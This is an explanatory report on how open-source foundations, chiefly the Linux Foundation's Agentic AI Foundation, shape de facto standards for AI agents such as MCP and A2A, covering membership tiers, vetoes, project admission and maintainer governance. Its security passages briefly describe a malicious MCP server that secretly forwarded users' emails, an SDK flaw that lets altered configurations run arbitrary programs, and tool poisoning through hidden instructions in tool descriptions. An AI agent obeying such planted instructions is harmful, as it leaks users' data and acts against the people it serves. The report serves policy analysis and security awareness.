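# How open-source foundations shape de facto safety standards for AI agents

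## Agents, standards and foundations: what a reader needs to know first

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, not only by producing text. Block (2025), the payments company behind Square and Cash App, describes such systems as acting "with minimal human direction". To act, an agent needs access to other people's software, which a handful of shared protocols now provide. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body inside the non-profit Linux Foundation. The AAIF's members fund it, and the largest of them sell agents. No law requires anyone to use MCP, but most builders follow it, so the people who edit it influence what users can see, permit and stop when an agent works for them.

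### An agent that books a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the invitation to a Lisbon conference in their mailbox and book a flight and a hotel. The agent's model only produces text. Software around the model turns some of that text into requests to outside programs, such as a mailbox search, a calendar lookup, a fare query to an airline, or a payment. The results come back as text, which the model uses to produce the next request. This loop repeats until the trip is booked or something fails.

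Each of those outside programs has its own interface. Without a shared format, every agent's developer has to write a separate connector for each program, so twenty agents and fifty programs could need a thousand connectors. With a shared format, developers implement it once for each agent and once for each program, which makes seventy implementations. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes MCP as an answer to this problem. An airline that wants agents as customers publishes an MCP server, a small program that exposes its booking functions in the shared format, and any agent that supports MCP can then use them.

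Google released a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 to let agents communicate with each other. For example, the user's agent might pass the hotel search to a hotel chain's own agent and get an offer back.

Protocols of this kind have network effects, meaning that each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the rest. An airline, for example, gains more from running a server when more agents can reach it. As a result, one protocol tends to become more widely used than its rivals, and builders then find it hard to leave.

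### Where standards come from

A de facto standard is a specification that most builders follow because others do, without a law or official body requiring it. A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has approved under set rules on openness, balance and appeal. Official approval does not guarantee use. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and an international telecommunications committee developed a full set of networking standards, the OSI model, with the backing of the European Community and of vendors including IBM. Its rival, TCP/IP, came from American researchers with defence funding. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, many of the ISO committees working on OSI coordinated their work by email over TCP/IP. OSI disappeared as a working system, though pieces of it survive. This was partly because the TCP/IP community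 demanded working implementations, while ISO's committees tried to finish the specification first. But TCP/IP also had a head start in the universities, and it is hard to say how much each factor counted.

The usual way to sort the sources of standards comes from the lawyer Biddle (2017), in *No Standard for Standards*. It has three kinds:

- Formal standards bodies, such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union, hold some direct or indirect authority from governments to make standards.
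- Consortia are private groups that develop a specification or shared code together without that authority. The groups behind USB and Bluetooth are examples.
- Single companies publish a specification of their own and promote it to everyone else.

Consortia are an important source of technical standards. Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* reports a 2010 count of 251 standards in one laptop computer. Consortia had developed 44% of them, formal bodies 36% and single companies 20%. The count is old and concerns a piece of hardware, but it shows nearly two thirds of the standards coming from outside the formal system.

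Bucknall and colleagues class the AAIF as a consortium and treat Anthropic's early work on MCP as a single-company standard. By that classification, the donation moved MCP from a single company to a consortium, and it remained a de facto standard throughout. Formal bodies and consortia can also work together. The IEEE, a formal body, wrote the 802.11 standards for wireless networking. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a consortium, named the technology, ran the conformance tests (tests that show whether a product does what the specification requires) and licensed the logo to products that passed.

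### What an open-source foundation does

Open-source code comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An open-source foundation is a non-profit body that holds a project's trademark and infrastructure and sets the rules for running it. Companies want one because, as a slide deck from the Linux Foundation (2023) puts it, "no one company trusts another company to own assets for the community". These assets are logos, trademarks, web domains, code repositories and the agreements that contributors sign, and whoever owns them can use them to control the project.

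The Linux Foundation therefore sets conditions for projects that want to join. The code must carry an open-source licence. The project must transfer its trademark, domain or repository account to a neutral owner. A written charter must separate business decisions from technical ones, and anyone must be able to take part in the technical work, whether or not they are a paying member. In return, the foundation provides a bank account and help with contracts, invoices, events and legal matters. *The Linux Foundation* (Perlow, 2020), an account on the foundation's own site, presents this support as relief for maintainers (the people with authority to accept or refuse changes to a project), most of whom do not want to run a non-profit.

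A foundation usually does not employ the developers who work on its projects. It may hire release engineers and community staff, but in the Linux Foundation's own model, the businesses that profit from a project hire people to work on it. One of the foundation's main assurances, as Perlow writes, is that a company's money does not let it appoint a committer (a developer who can approve changes) or set a project's priorities, because those who do the work make the decisions. But if most of those people work for sponsors, hiring developers can give a company influence that paying dues does not. From here on, "sponsor" means a company that pays dues to a foundation or pays staff to work on its projects.

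A foundation also can't enforce much, since it has no inspectors and no power to fine. Bucknall and colleagues point out that builders who implement MCP remain free to deviate from it, and that such protocols succeed through "soft power and network effects". Open-source licences expressly permit anyone to change the code. The nearest thing to a sanction is withholding a trademarked name or logo from a product that fails a conformance test, as the Wi-Fi Alliance does, but this only works if customers look for the logo.

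### Trade associations, charities and directed funds

American tax law exempts several kinds of non-profit from income tax, and open-source foundations mostly fall under two of them. The Linux Foundation is a trade association under section 501(c)(6), according to its *About LFX Crowdfunding*. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines such an association as a group of persons with a common business interest, whose purpose is to promote that interest. It must work to improve conditions for a whole line of business, and it may lobby to do so. A charity under section 501(c)(3) must serve purposes from a fixed list, which includes charitable, scientific and educational purposes and testing for public safety, according to the IRS's *Exempt organization types*. Gifts to a charity are tax-deductible, and the law heavily restricts its lobbying. Williamson's *FOSS Nonprofits* lists the Apache Software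 Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation among the charities, and the Linux, Eclipse and OpenStack foundations among the trade associations.

A foundation's tax category limits what it may pursue, but its charter or bylaws determine who has power in it. A trade association for companies that build agents fulfils its legal purpose when it improves business for those companies. Public safety may well be good for business, since few people will give an agent they distrust access to their email, but the tax category does not require the association to put safety first. Riehle (2018), who writes on open-source organisations, argued that the choice of category "eventually" does not matter, and pointed to Eclipse as a trade association that guided software development much as Apache did. The bylaws of the OpenInfra Foundation (formerly the OpenStack Foundation) partly support that view. They also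 set it up as a trade association, but they let anyone with an interest in its purpose apply to become an individual member and vote for some of the directors.

OpenAI (2025), one of the AAIF's founders, describes it as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation. This means the AAIF is a budget inside the Linux Foundation with its own charter, members and governing board, rather than a separate non-profit. The charter of another such fund, the eBPF Foundation, shows how the arrangement works. The fund exists to "raise, budget and spend funds" for a set of technical projects. Its members must also be members of the Linux Foundation. Its governing board approves a yearly budget, and a separate committee of maintainers coordinates the technical side. The Linux Foundation, however, keeps custody of the money and final authority over its use, and takes 9% of the first million dollars received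 each year and 6% of the rest. The Linux Foundation or its subsidiary holds the trademarks, including any that belong to a conformance programme, and the Linux Foundation must approve changes to the charter.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025, with three projects: MCP from Anthropic, goose from Block and AGENTS.md from OpenAI. The announcement named 49 members, including eight in the top, platinum tier: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Another 97 organisations joined in the round that the AAIF announced on 24 February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and by 22 October 2026 the total had reached 305 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The latest arrivals included the Gates Foundation, the Royal Bank of Canada and the National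 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. NIST joined as an associate member, a free tier that carries no vote according to the AAIF's membership page, while each platinum member has a guaranteed seat on the governing board.

The number of projects grew from three to ten over the same period. The last four all joined on 22 October 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced them at its conference in San Jose. The descriptions below draw on that announcement and the foundation's project list, and the joining months for the middle three come from Bucknall and colleagues.

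| Project | Joined | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | December 2025 | A protocol that connects agents to tools and data; from Anthropic |
| goose | December 2025 | An open-source agent that can install, run, edit and test software; from Block |
| AGENTS.md | December 2025 | A plain file format for giving coding agents instructions about a particular software project; from OpenAI |
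| agentgateway | June 2026 | Software that manages connections between agents, models and tools |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | August 2026 | A protocol for agents to communicate and exchange tasks; first released by Google |
| Agent Router | September 2026 | A gateway between applications, models and MCP tools, through which a company's platform team controls access and usage |
| Agent Skills | October 2026 | A format for packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed; from Anthropic |
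| Open Responses | October 2026 | A common format for requests to language models from different providers; from OpenAI |
| OpenEnv | October 2026 | A framework for building environments in which to train agents; from Hugging Face |
| OpenSandbox | October 2026 | A platform for running agents and their code in a sandbox, an isolated space; from Alibaba |

Only about half of these are standards in the sense defined above. MCP, A2A, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Open Responses are protocols or formats that other people implement in their own products. The rest, such as goose, are mainly software. A safety rule in MCP can reach every product that follows MCP, whereas a safety feature in goose reaches goose's users.

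### Interoperability, security and oversight

In its case for the AAIF, OpenAI writes that "Open standards make agents safer, easier to build, and more portable". A standard can have some of these effects without the others.

Interoperability means that products from different makers work together. The trip-booking agent and the airline's server are interoperable if the agent can use the server without a custom connector.

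Security means defence against attackers. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over fifteen versions before its maker added code that secretly sent copies of emails to an outside server. Interoperability worked as intended, and the emails leaked through the agents' connections to the server.

Oversight means that people can supervise the agent itself. Suppose there is no attacker, but the agent misreads the invitation and buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. Every connection is properly authenticated and every message is well formed, but the user has no chance to approve the payment or stop the agent in time. Such supervision depends on six functions: identity, permission, approval, record, interruption and containment.

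Some mechanisms serve both security and oversight. A spending limit, for example, caps the damage whether a thief makes the purchase or an agent makes it by mistake. But a protocol can be well defended against outsiders and still give the user no way to check what the agent is about to do. The way the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) divides its work partly reflects this. The seven working groups it lists include "identity and trust", "security and privacy", "observability and traceability" and "governance, risk and regulatory alignment". None is named for human oversight, so the subject is spread across several groups.

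### Capture and fragmentation

Capture, one of two things that can go wrong with any shared standard, happens when a standard-setting process serves the interests of the firms that dominate it at the expense of its stated purpose. For example, a proposal might require agents to get the user's confirmation before any payment, and companies that earn a commission on completed bookings might have it weakened to a suggestion. Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP's lead maintainers could steer the protocol towards their own employer's products, or block functions that would help competitors, but they state that they are not claiming any actual abuse. Concentrated control makes capture possible, but showing that it has happened requires evidence of decisions that served the dominant firms and damaged the process's purpose.

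Fragmentation means rival or incompatible specifications for the same job, or versions of one specification that no longer work together. In March 2025 IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol for communication between agents, and a month later Google released A2A for the same purpose. If the user's agent supports one and the hotel's agent supports only the other, someone has to build software to translate between them. Even then, a request for approval that one protocol can carry may have no equivalent in the other.

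Reducing fragmentation can make capture more damaging, and escaping capture can cause fragmentation. OpenAI justified the AAIF as protection against "incompatible silos". A single home for the main protocols does offer that protection, but it also gives anyone who captures the foundation influence over all of those protocols. The traditional way to escape a captured open-source project is to fork it, which means copying the code and continuing under another name, but this is itself a form of fragmentation. For MCP, Bucknall and colleagues think direct competition is probably infeasible by now, partly because the companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the AAIF. If they are right, people who want agents to be supervisable have to work largely through the existing foundation. This raises the questions of whether a foundation that depends on companies selling agents can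 produce standards for overseeing those agents, and how someone without a seat on its board could get an oversight requirement written into them and followed.

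## How a company's project becomes the standard

MCP became a foundation project thirteen months after Anthropic released it, and Anthropic's main rivals already supported it by then. A project that becomes a de facto standard usually passes through five steps: release with working code, adoption by rivals, donation to a foundation, official software kits and registries, and default status. The order can vary. MCP's software kits came out with the first release, and Google donated A2A before it had a stable version. Different people make the decisions at each step, so someone who wants a protocol to include an oversight requirement needs to know who is deciding and how much can still be changed.

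### Release with working code

At the start, a single company decides what the protocol covers. When Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, it published the specification with software development kits (SDKs, libraries of ready-made code that handle the protocol's messages), support for MCP in its Claude desktop app, and a collection of servers. Some connected to popular products such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, so developers could do something useful with MCP on the first day. Outsiders soon added more servers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) traced an unofficial Google Calendar server to 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August.

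If the company leaves something out at this stage, someone has to add it later, when other people's products already depend on the first version. For example, Bucknall and colleagues recount that MCP gained a scheme for authorising access to restricted servers only in March 2025, and then as an optional feature.

### Adoption by rivals

On 26 March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would support MCP. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025), support began in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, with the ChatGPT desktop app and a developer interface to follow. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, still owned MCP at the time.

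A shared protocol reduces the amount of integration work for developers. To connect 10 agent products to 1,000 tools, they would need 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but only 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 implementations with one. The maker of an eleventh agent would need 1,000 new connectors without the protocol, but only one implementation with it.

Without a shared protocol, developers would write connectors only for the popular pairs, not all 10,000, so part of the benefit is that even an obscure tool works with every agent. Supporting MCP gave OpenAI's agents access to servers that other people had written with Claude in mind. If OpenAI had launched a rival protocol, it would have had to persuade those people to do the work again.

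### Why an early lead is hard to reverse

The connector arithmetic is an argument for having one protocol, and network effects favour the one that more agents already support. Suppose that eight of the ten agents support protocol A and two support protocol B. A company that has time to implement only one for its new tool will choose B only if each connection through B is worth more than four times as much as one through A. Most companies will therefore choose A, and the next agent maker will find even more tools there. A rival protocol would face the same handicap even if it had better ways to approve or record an agent's actions.

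In the same example, the agent makers could overcome this barrier. If all ten added B alongside A, it would take only ten more implementations, and every toolmaker could then choose either one. Toolmakers can't do this themselves, because supporting B gains them nothing until agents support it too. A few large agent makers could make room for a rival with little work if they agreed to, but the largest are already members of the AAIF.

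An early lead also helps a protocol keep its position when its content changes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's version of 28 July 2026 was the largest change since its launch. It removed sessions, the record of an ongoing connection on which many remote servers had relied. The foundation nevertheless reports that tool calls through MCP surged that summer. A rival making the same change would have had to win users first.

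### Donation to a foundation

A project's owner decides whether to donate it, when, and to whom. When Anthropic donated MCP on 9 December 2025, the protocol had already beaten its competitors. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported over 97 million SDK downloads a month and 10,000 active servers. Products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported MCP. The donation put MCP's name and infrastructure under a neutral owner, but it didn't change who decided what went into the protocol. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's assurance that MCP's governance model would stay the same.

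The donation's effect on cooperation between rivals is less clear. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits it with enabling MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools return interactive forms and dashboards. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the extension together and launched it on 26 January 2026. Nalley, an Amazon Web Services employee, chairs the governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) and has an interest in the donation's success. OpenAI had adopted MCP more than eight months before the donation, and MCP Apps came out only seven weeks after it, so some of the cooperation probably began earlier. A more convincing benefit is reassurance for companies that have not yet committed to MCP. The AAIF's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* argues that contributors hesitate to invest in something a competitor owns.

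Google donated A2A much earlier in its life. It released the protocol in April 2025, and on 23 June the Linux Foundation (2025) announced A2A as one of its projects. The founding organisations included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. Google wrote that neutral governance would keep the protocol "vendor-agnostic and community-driven". IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A that August. The first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), so Google's competitors had joined while the design was still unsettled. The stable version added signed agent cards, an identity function that lets one agent check cryptographically who published another agent's description of itself.

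On 17 August 2026 A2A moved again, from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the AAIF. Mazin Gilbert, the AAIF's executive director, explained the move in Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) by saying that companies "want the whole stack to be open", not just one protocol.

The evidence for A2A's adoption is weaker than the evidence for MCP's. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations, but an organisation can support a protocol without using it much. Named deployments are more informative. Huawei, for example, uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones' operating system, to agents in other companies' apps.

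### Official software kits and registries

Most developers use an official SDK instead of writing their own code from the specification. The people who maintain these SDKs therefore decide what thousands of products do by default.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a case from April 2026, when the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official kits pass the command that starts a local server straight to the computer's operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter an agent's configuration can use this to run any program, and every server built on the kits has the same problem. One proposed fix, letting agents launch only verified servers, would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Although Anthropic had donated MCP four months earlier, it was still the one to respond. It said this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes a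 trustworthy configuration and leaves safeguards to the developers of each application.

A good default could spread the same way. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the kits could alert users when their agent connects to an unverified server.

A registry is a catalogue where developers publish servers and other people find them. Its operators can refuse to list a server, but those of MCP's official registry have used little of that power. They have put off source code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning (hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description) until later versions. Stricter rules would also have had limited reach, because in February 2026 the official registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery, a separate registry that Stein used. Developers who disliked the rules could have published elsewhere.

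### Default status

A protocol becomes the default through many separate decisions. Companies and developers each choose what their customers' products already support, and at some point newcomers stop comparing alternatives. MCP appears to have reached this point during 2025. Stein found that every agent-related project among GitHub's ten most popular new repositories in the first half of that year either built MCP infrastructure or integrated MCP. In May 2026, *ADR* (2026), a paper on securing companies' agents, described MCP as the "de facto" integration layer in both research and business.

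MCP spread very quickly, even by a conservative count of its servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. Their figure comes from Stein, who began with 73,338 candidates from GitHub and Smithery. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, entries that were not really servers, and servers without clearly defined tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The count of 19,388 is the better guide to the number of working public servers, though it omits private ones.

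Use is also more concentrated than these totals suggest. Companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google publish official servers for their own services. These servers offer about 5% of the tools in Stein's data but account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they only record installations. But if the pattern holds for actual use, a safety rule that these companies followed would cover more than half of it, even if the thousands of hobbyists who publish the other servers changed nothing.

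### The precedent of TCP/IP

TCP/IP's win over the formally designed OSI model is the best-known case of a standard already in wide use beating one with official support. Bucknall and colleagues' account also shows how an owner can speed up adoption. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET, the US defence department's research network, permanently disabled its older protocol, leaving only TCP/IP in operation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which still maintains the internet's main protocols, began only in 1986. When commercial restrictions on internet traffic ended in 1995, TCP/IP was already the foundation of global networking.

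OSI's designers had to reconcile competing interests within ISO, and the resulting specifications were so complex that developers struggled to make their products work together. Mandates to use OSI in the United States and Europe faded once TCP/IP had become impossible to displace. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that faster industry projects may overtake policymakers who rely only on formal processes. That seems right for agents too, since the International Telecommunication Union has only started to develop agent standards.

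Public money paid for the early internet, whereas companies with agents to sell have paid for almost all of the agent protocols now in use. ARPANET also had an owner who could require every user to switch to a new protocol on the same day. No one can do that for MCP, so omissions in its early versions are harder to correct.

### How the AAIF admits a project

The AAIF's governing board appointed a Technical Committee to define the entry requirements and review proposals. The Agentic AI Foundation set out the procedure in its public repository of project proposals, and as of June 2026 it worked as follows:

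1. Someone submits a proposal through a public form. The project does not have to belong to a member of the foundation.
2. The applicants prepare a presentation with help from the foundation's staff, and the Technical Committee discusses it at a scheduled meeting.
3. The committee votes. Acceptance needs an absolute majority of all its members, which means five of the eight representatives, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.
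4. The Governing Board gives final approval. For the foundation's first three years, the platinum members that have contributed projects can also veto new ones.

Applicants the committee rejects can reapply after three months if they have made tangible progress. Acceptance does not bring membership or a seat on the board.

Until the summer of 2026, an accepted project entered one of two phases, Growth or Impact, and both required wide-scale use. For example, agentgateway, which joined that June, reported more than 300 active contributors from over 60 organisations (agentgateway, 2026). The foundation then added a lower phase, Sandbox. *Catch Them Early*, by the AAIF's chief technology officer, explains the new system (Surtani, 2026).

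| Phase | What a project needs to enter | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A working implementation; a named, active maintainer; and either early outside interest or a credible case that the project needs to exist | Basic infrastructure, without funding or marketing; a checkpoint after six months; twelve months to apply for Growth |
| Growth | Production use by two unaffiliated organisations; commits (code changes) from at least two organisations over six months; a written growth plan that a Technical Committee sponsor accepts | The project works towards its own definition of Impact, set out in the plan |
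| Impact | Wide-scale use | The highest phase |

If a Sandbox project misses the twelve-month deadline, the committee opens a discussion about archiving it. Surtani presents this deadline as the answer to the criticism that a foundation with a low bar merely collects projects. The AAIF plans to publish how many projects it accepts, graduates and archives each year. Surtani writes that if the foundation has archived nothing after two years, it is being too conservative.

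The Growth tests are easy to check but are weak evidence of independence. Under Surtani's wording of the second test, a company could write nearly all of a project's code and still pass if someone from another organisation contributed something. Surtani calls the two-organisation threshold a judgement call and invites criticism of it.

### Kubernetes and the right time to join

The AAIF took its original bar for admitting projects from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), another Linux Foundation fund. The CNCF began in 2015 with Kubernetes, Google's system for running software across many machines. Surtani argues that a high bar made sense for the CNCF because cloud computing was nearly ten years old and had enough established projects to admit. Kubernetes drew on a decade of experience with Borg, Google's internal system, and the CNCF's second project, Prometheus, was also mature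 and in production. Agentic AI is about two years old, and Surtani complains that "We inherited CNCF's bar without inheriting CNCF's conditions". Surtani thinks a foundation with only that bar admits projects that have already succeeded.

Some developers used the same comparison to argue that MCP should have waited. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes a commenter who thought it "far too early" to donate a protocol barely a year old, and who contrasted MCP with the relatively proven Kubernetes. Kubernetes had also been public for only about a year when the CNCF was formed, since Google released it in June 2014. The stronger difference is that Kubernetes had a decade of internal use behind it. MCP's designers had nothing similar to learn from, which may help explain why they had to change it so heavily in July 2026.

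Surtani argues for early entry because setting up neutral governance is easy while a project is small and causes fights later. Surtani's example is the merger of two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, which Surtani says was painful because of governance, not technology. The argument is plausible, and the CNCF's own practice now supports it. The CNCF also has a Sandbox stage for experimental projects that may fail or change in ways that break existing uses. The AAIF had copied the CNCF's later stages and was adding the earliest one.

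### Whether any admission test concerns safety

The tests in Surtani's account measure adoption, community and commitment to the foundation, but none measures safety. Surtani specifically rules out scanning, funding and marketing for Sandbox projects. In its guide for applicants, the foundation comes a little closer to testing for safety. It looks for projects that are ready to operate with "clear governance and security practices" and that improve at least one item on a list that includes observability and governance, both of which can help people supervise agents. But a project can meet that last condition by making developers' work easier. The guide doesn't require a protocol to let a user approve a payment or stop an agent.

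LF Energy, a Linux Foundation fund for energy-sector software, has a more demanding admission test. Its *Project Lifecycle* requires projects entering the Incubation stage to hold a "Passing" badge from the Open Source Security Foundation. The badge is a checklist of good development practice, including how a project handles vulnerability reports. It concerns security, not oversight, but it is a precedent for an admission condition other than popularity. The AAIF could write a similar condition for oversight, for instance by requiring every protocol entering Growth to document which of the six oversight functions it supports and which it leaves to others.

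Such a condition would work best on young projects that want the foundation's help. The foundation had little to bargain with in MCP's case, because MCP was the main reason for creating the foundation.

The Sandbox phase also lets safety researchers apply with projects that would not have met the old requirements. A small team with a working protocol for recording human approvals could now apply with one maintainer and a good case for the project. It would then have a year to find two unaffiliated organisations to use the protocol in production. Admission would give the team a neutral home but would not oblige MCP or A2A to adopt the protocol, and the team would still need five votes on a committee whose members the eight platinum companies appoint.

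## Reading the charter: who holds the votes and vetoes

The eight companies that appoint the AAIF's Technical Committee also fill eight of the nine seats on its governing board. They have no reserved seats in MCP itself, where two people have the final word on the specification. To find out who can decide what, a reader needs the foundation's charter, the charter of its technical committee and the governance rules of the individual project. Four questions cover most of what matters in them:

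- Who gets a seat, and does each member have one or do many members share it?
- How many votes does a decision need, and does the threshold count everyone or only those present?
- Can anyone block a decision alone, and if so, on which subjects and until when?
- Who can propose a change to the rules, and who has to approve it?

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) lists prices and benefits on its membership page, but the benefits are subject to the charter, so the page is not a substitute for it. In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues published an analysis comparing the AAIF's two charters with the rules of two other Linux Foundation funds.

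### Tiers, dues and the cap on Platinum members

The AAIF has four membership tiers. The dues below are the listed prices for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Listed dues | Governing board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat for the whole tier | None |
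| Silver | $5,000 (under 100 employees) to $75,000 (5,000 or more) | None | None |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | None | None |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same eight as at the launch. No other company can join them now. Bucknall and colleagues quote the charter's rule that "at no time may there be more than eight (8) Platinum Members", and the membership page marks the tier as "Not Available". The charter allows the cap to be raised, but a few of the existing Platinum members can currently block an increase.

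Gold membership has no such limit and has grown quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation announced 18 new Gold members in February 2026 and four more in May. It added Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo in August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and seven more members joined in October. At least 32 have joined since the launch, and they share one board seat with the earlier Gold members.

At list prices, 32 Gold memberships cost $6.4 million (32 × $200,000) and the eight Platinum memberships cost $2.8 million (8 × $350,000). If all 32 Gold companies are still members and pay the listed rate, the Gold tier pays more than twice as much as the Platinum tier but has one vote to Platinum's eight. Payment alone is no longer enough to get a Platinum seat. The eight Platinum companies had to pay for theirs, but they have them because they joined at the start.

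### Counting the votes

The governing board controls the budget, oversees outreach and gives final approval to new projects. Each of the eight Platinum companies appoints one person to it, and the Gold members together elect a ninth. The AAIF's other 297 members therefore have one of the nine votes between them, and only the Gold members among them help choose who casts it. Zhong Wu of the e-commerce company Shopify has held the Gold seat since January 2026.

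With nine people voting, five votes make a majority, so the Gold representative's vote can change the result only when the Platinum members split four to four.

The second of the four questions matters because low attendance can reduce these numbers. PQCA is a Linux Foundation alliance for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Its *TAC Charter* sets the quorum at half of the voting representatives and gives each of them one vote. With the same quorum, a board of nine could meet with five people, and three of them would be a majority.

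Seats can also go unfilled. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed only eight people. The chair was an AWS employee and the treasurer a Google employee. The page listed nobody from Block, which has a right to a seat.

Each of the eight Platinum companies has one member on the Technical Committee, which reviews proposed projects and oversees the foundation's technical vision. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's list of members, Anthropic's representative chairs the committee and Microsoft's is co-chair. A new project needs five of the eight votes, so four companies can block it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. A project that passes goes to the board, where the same eight companies vote again.

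### The veto during the start-up period

The veto over new projects that some Platinum members hold for the AAIF's first three years also covers other decisions. During this "startup period", as the charter calls it, Platinum members that have contributed projects can block three further kinds of decision, as Bucknall and colleagues explain:

- amendments to the charter
- new rules or policies
- an increase in the cap on Platinum members

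According to Bucknall and colleagues, three companies hold this veto, and Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each use it alone. If the board voted eight to one to give Associate members a seat, and Anthropic cast the one vote against, it could still block the change. The veto would also cover a new policy requiring every project to document how users can stop an agent.

A veto can matter even if no one uses it, because people may not propose what they expect a company to block. But having a veto isn't evidence that a company has obstructed anything. In September 2026 Surtani reported that the board and the Technical Committee had approved the Sandbox phase, which eased the requirements for new projects. None of the three companies stopped it, though any one of them could have if it counted as a new policy.

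It is unclear whether Google gained the same veto when A2A moved into the AAIF in August 2026. Google qualifies on a broad reading of the rule, because it is a Platinum member and A2A was originally its project. On a narrower reading it does not, because it had given A2A to the Linux Foundation before the AAIF existed, which arguably makes the Linux Foundation the contributor. Bucknall and colleagues, writing after the move, still name only the original three companies. This favours the narrower reading, but they do not discuss Google's case. The answer depends on how the charter defines a contribution and whether contributions made after the launch count.

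The end date also depends on the charter's wording. Three years from the public launch would be 9 December 2028, but the period may run from another date, such as the charter's adoption or the board's first meeting. When the period ends, the vetoes lapse, but the eight Platinum members will still have eight of the nine board votes unless they agree to change that.

A company outside the Platinum tier does not gain a veto by contributing a project. Alibaba, a Gold member, contributed the sandbox platform OpenSandbox in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) quotes Xiaobin Xu, Alibaba's head of development infrastructure, as saying of the project that "we don't want its future to be defined by a single company". Alibaba gave up sole control of OpenSandbox by donating it, but still has only a share of the Gold tier's one vote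 in the foundation.

### Who controls MCP

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) decide what the protocol requires. The AAIF's board can fund or promote MCP, but a majority on the board does not give a company control over the specification. MCP's governance document reserves no seats for companies and assigns each role to a person rather than to that person's employer.

Model Context Protocol has two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who can veto any decision by the other maintainers and who appoint and remove the core maintainers. Under the project's *contributor ladder*, which defines each role, they hold their positions for life and can each use these powers alone. Six core maintainers below them meet every two weeks to vote on proposals and steer the specification. Ordinary maintainers look after particular areas, such as one of the software kits.

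Lead maintainers serve "for life", meaning their terms have no end date, but they can still leave. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's inventors, is a former lead maintainer who now has emeritus status, with no duties or powers. When a lead maintainer leaves, the remaining one chooses the successor. The core maintainers choose only if no lead maintainer remains.

The rules provide few ways to remove a lead maintainer against their will. Core maintainers can find that a lead maintainer is unable to continue serving, and a general clause allows the project to revoke any role for misconduct or long inactivity. Neither provision covers a lead maintainer who is active and well behaved but whose decisions most contributors oppose. Other projects do provide for this. Bucknall and colleagues point out that PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models, also has a lead maintainer with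 final authority, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

Changing MCP's governance takes three steps:

1. A lead maintainer proposes the amendment in writing, with the exact wording and the reasons for it. Nobody else can do this, not even a core maintainer.
2. After at least five days for comments, two-thirds of all core maintainers approve it in a recorded vote.
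3. LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company through which MCP is set up, gives its approval.

The lead maintainers belong to the core maintainer group, so the vote in the second step appears to involve eight people. A two-thirds majority therefore requires six votes. If both lead maintainers support an amendment, they need four of the other six members to agree. This is only a limited check on the lead maintainers, because they can replace the people whose votes they need.

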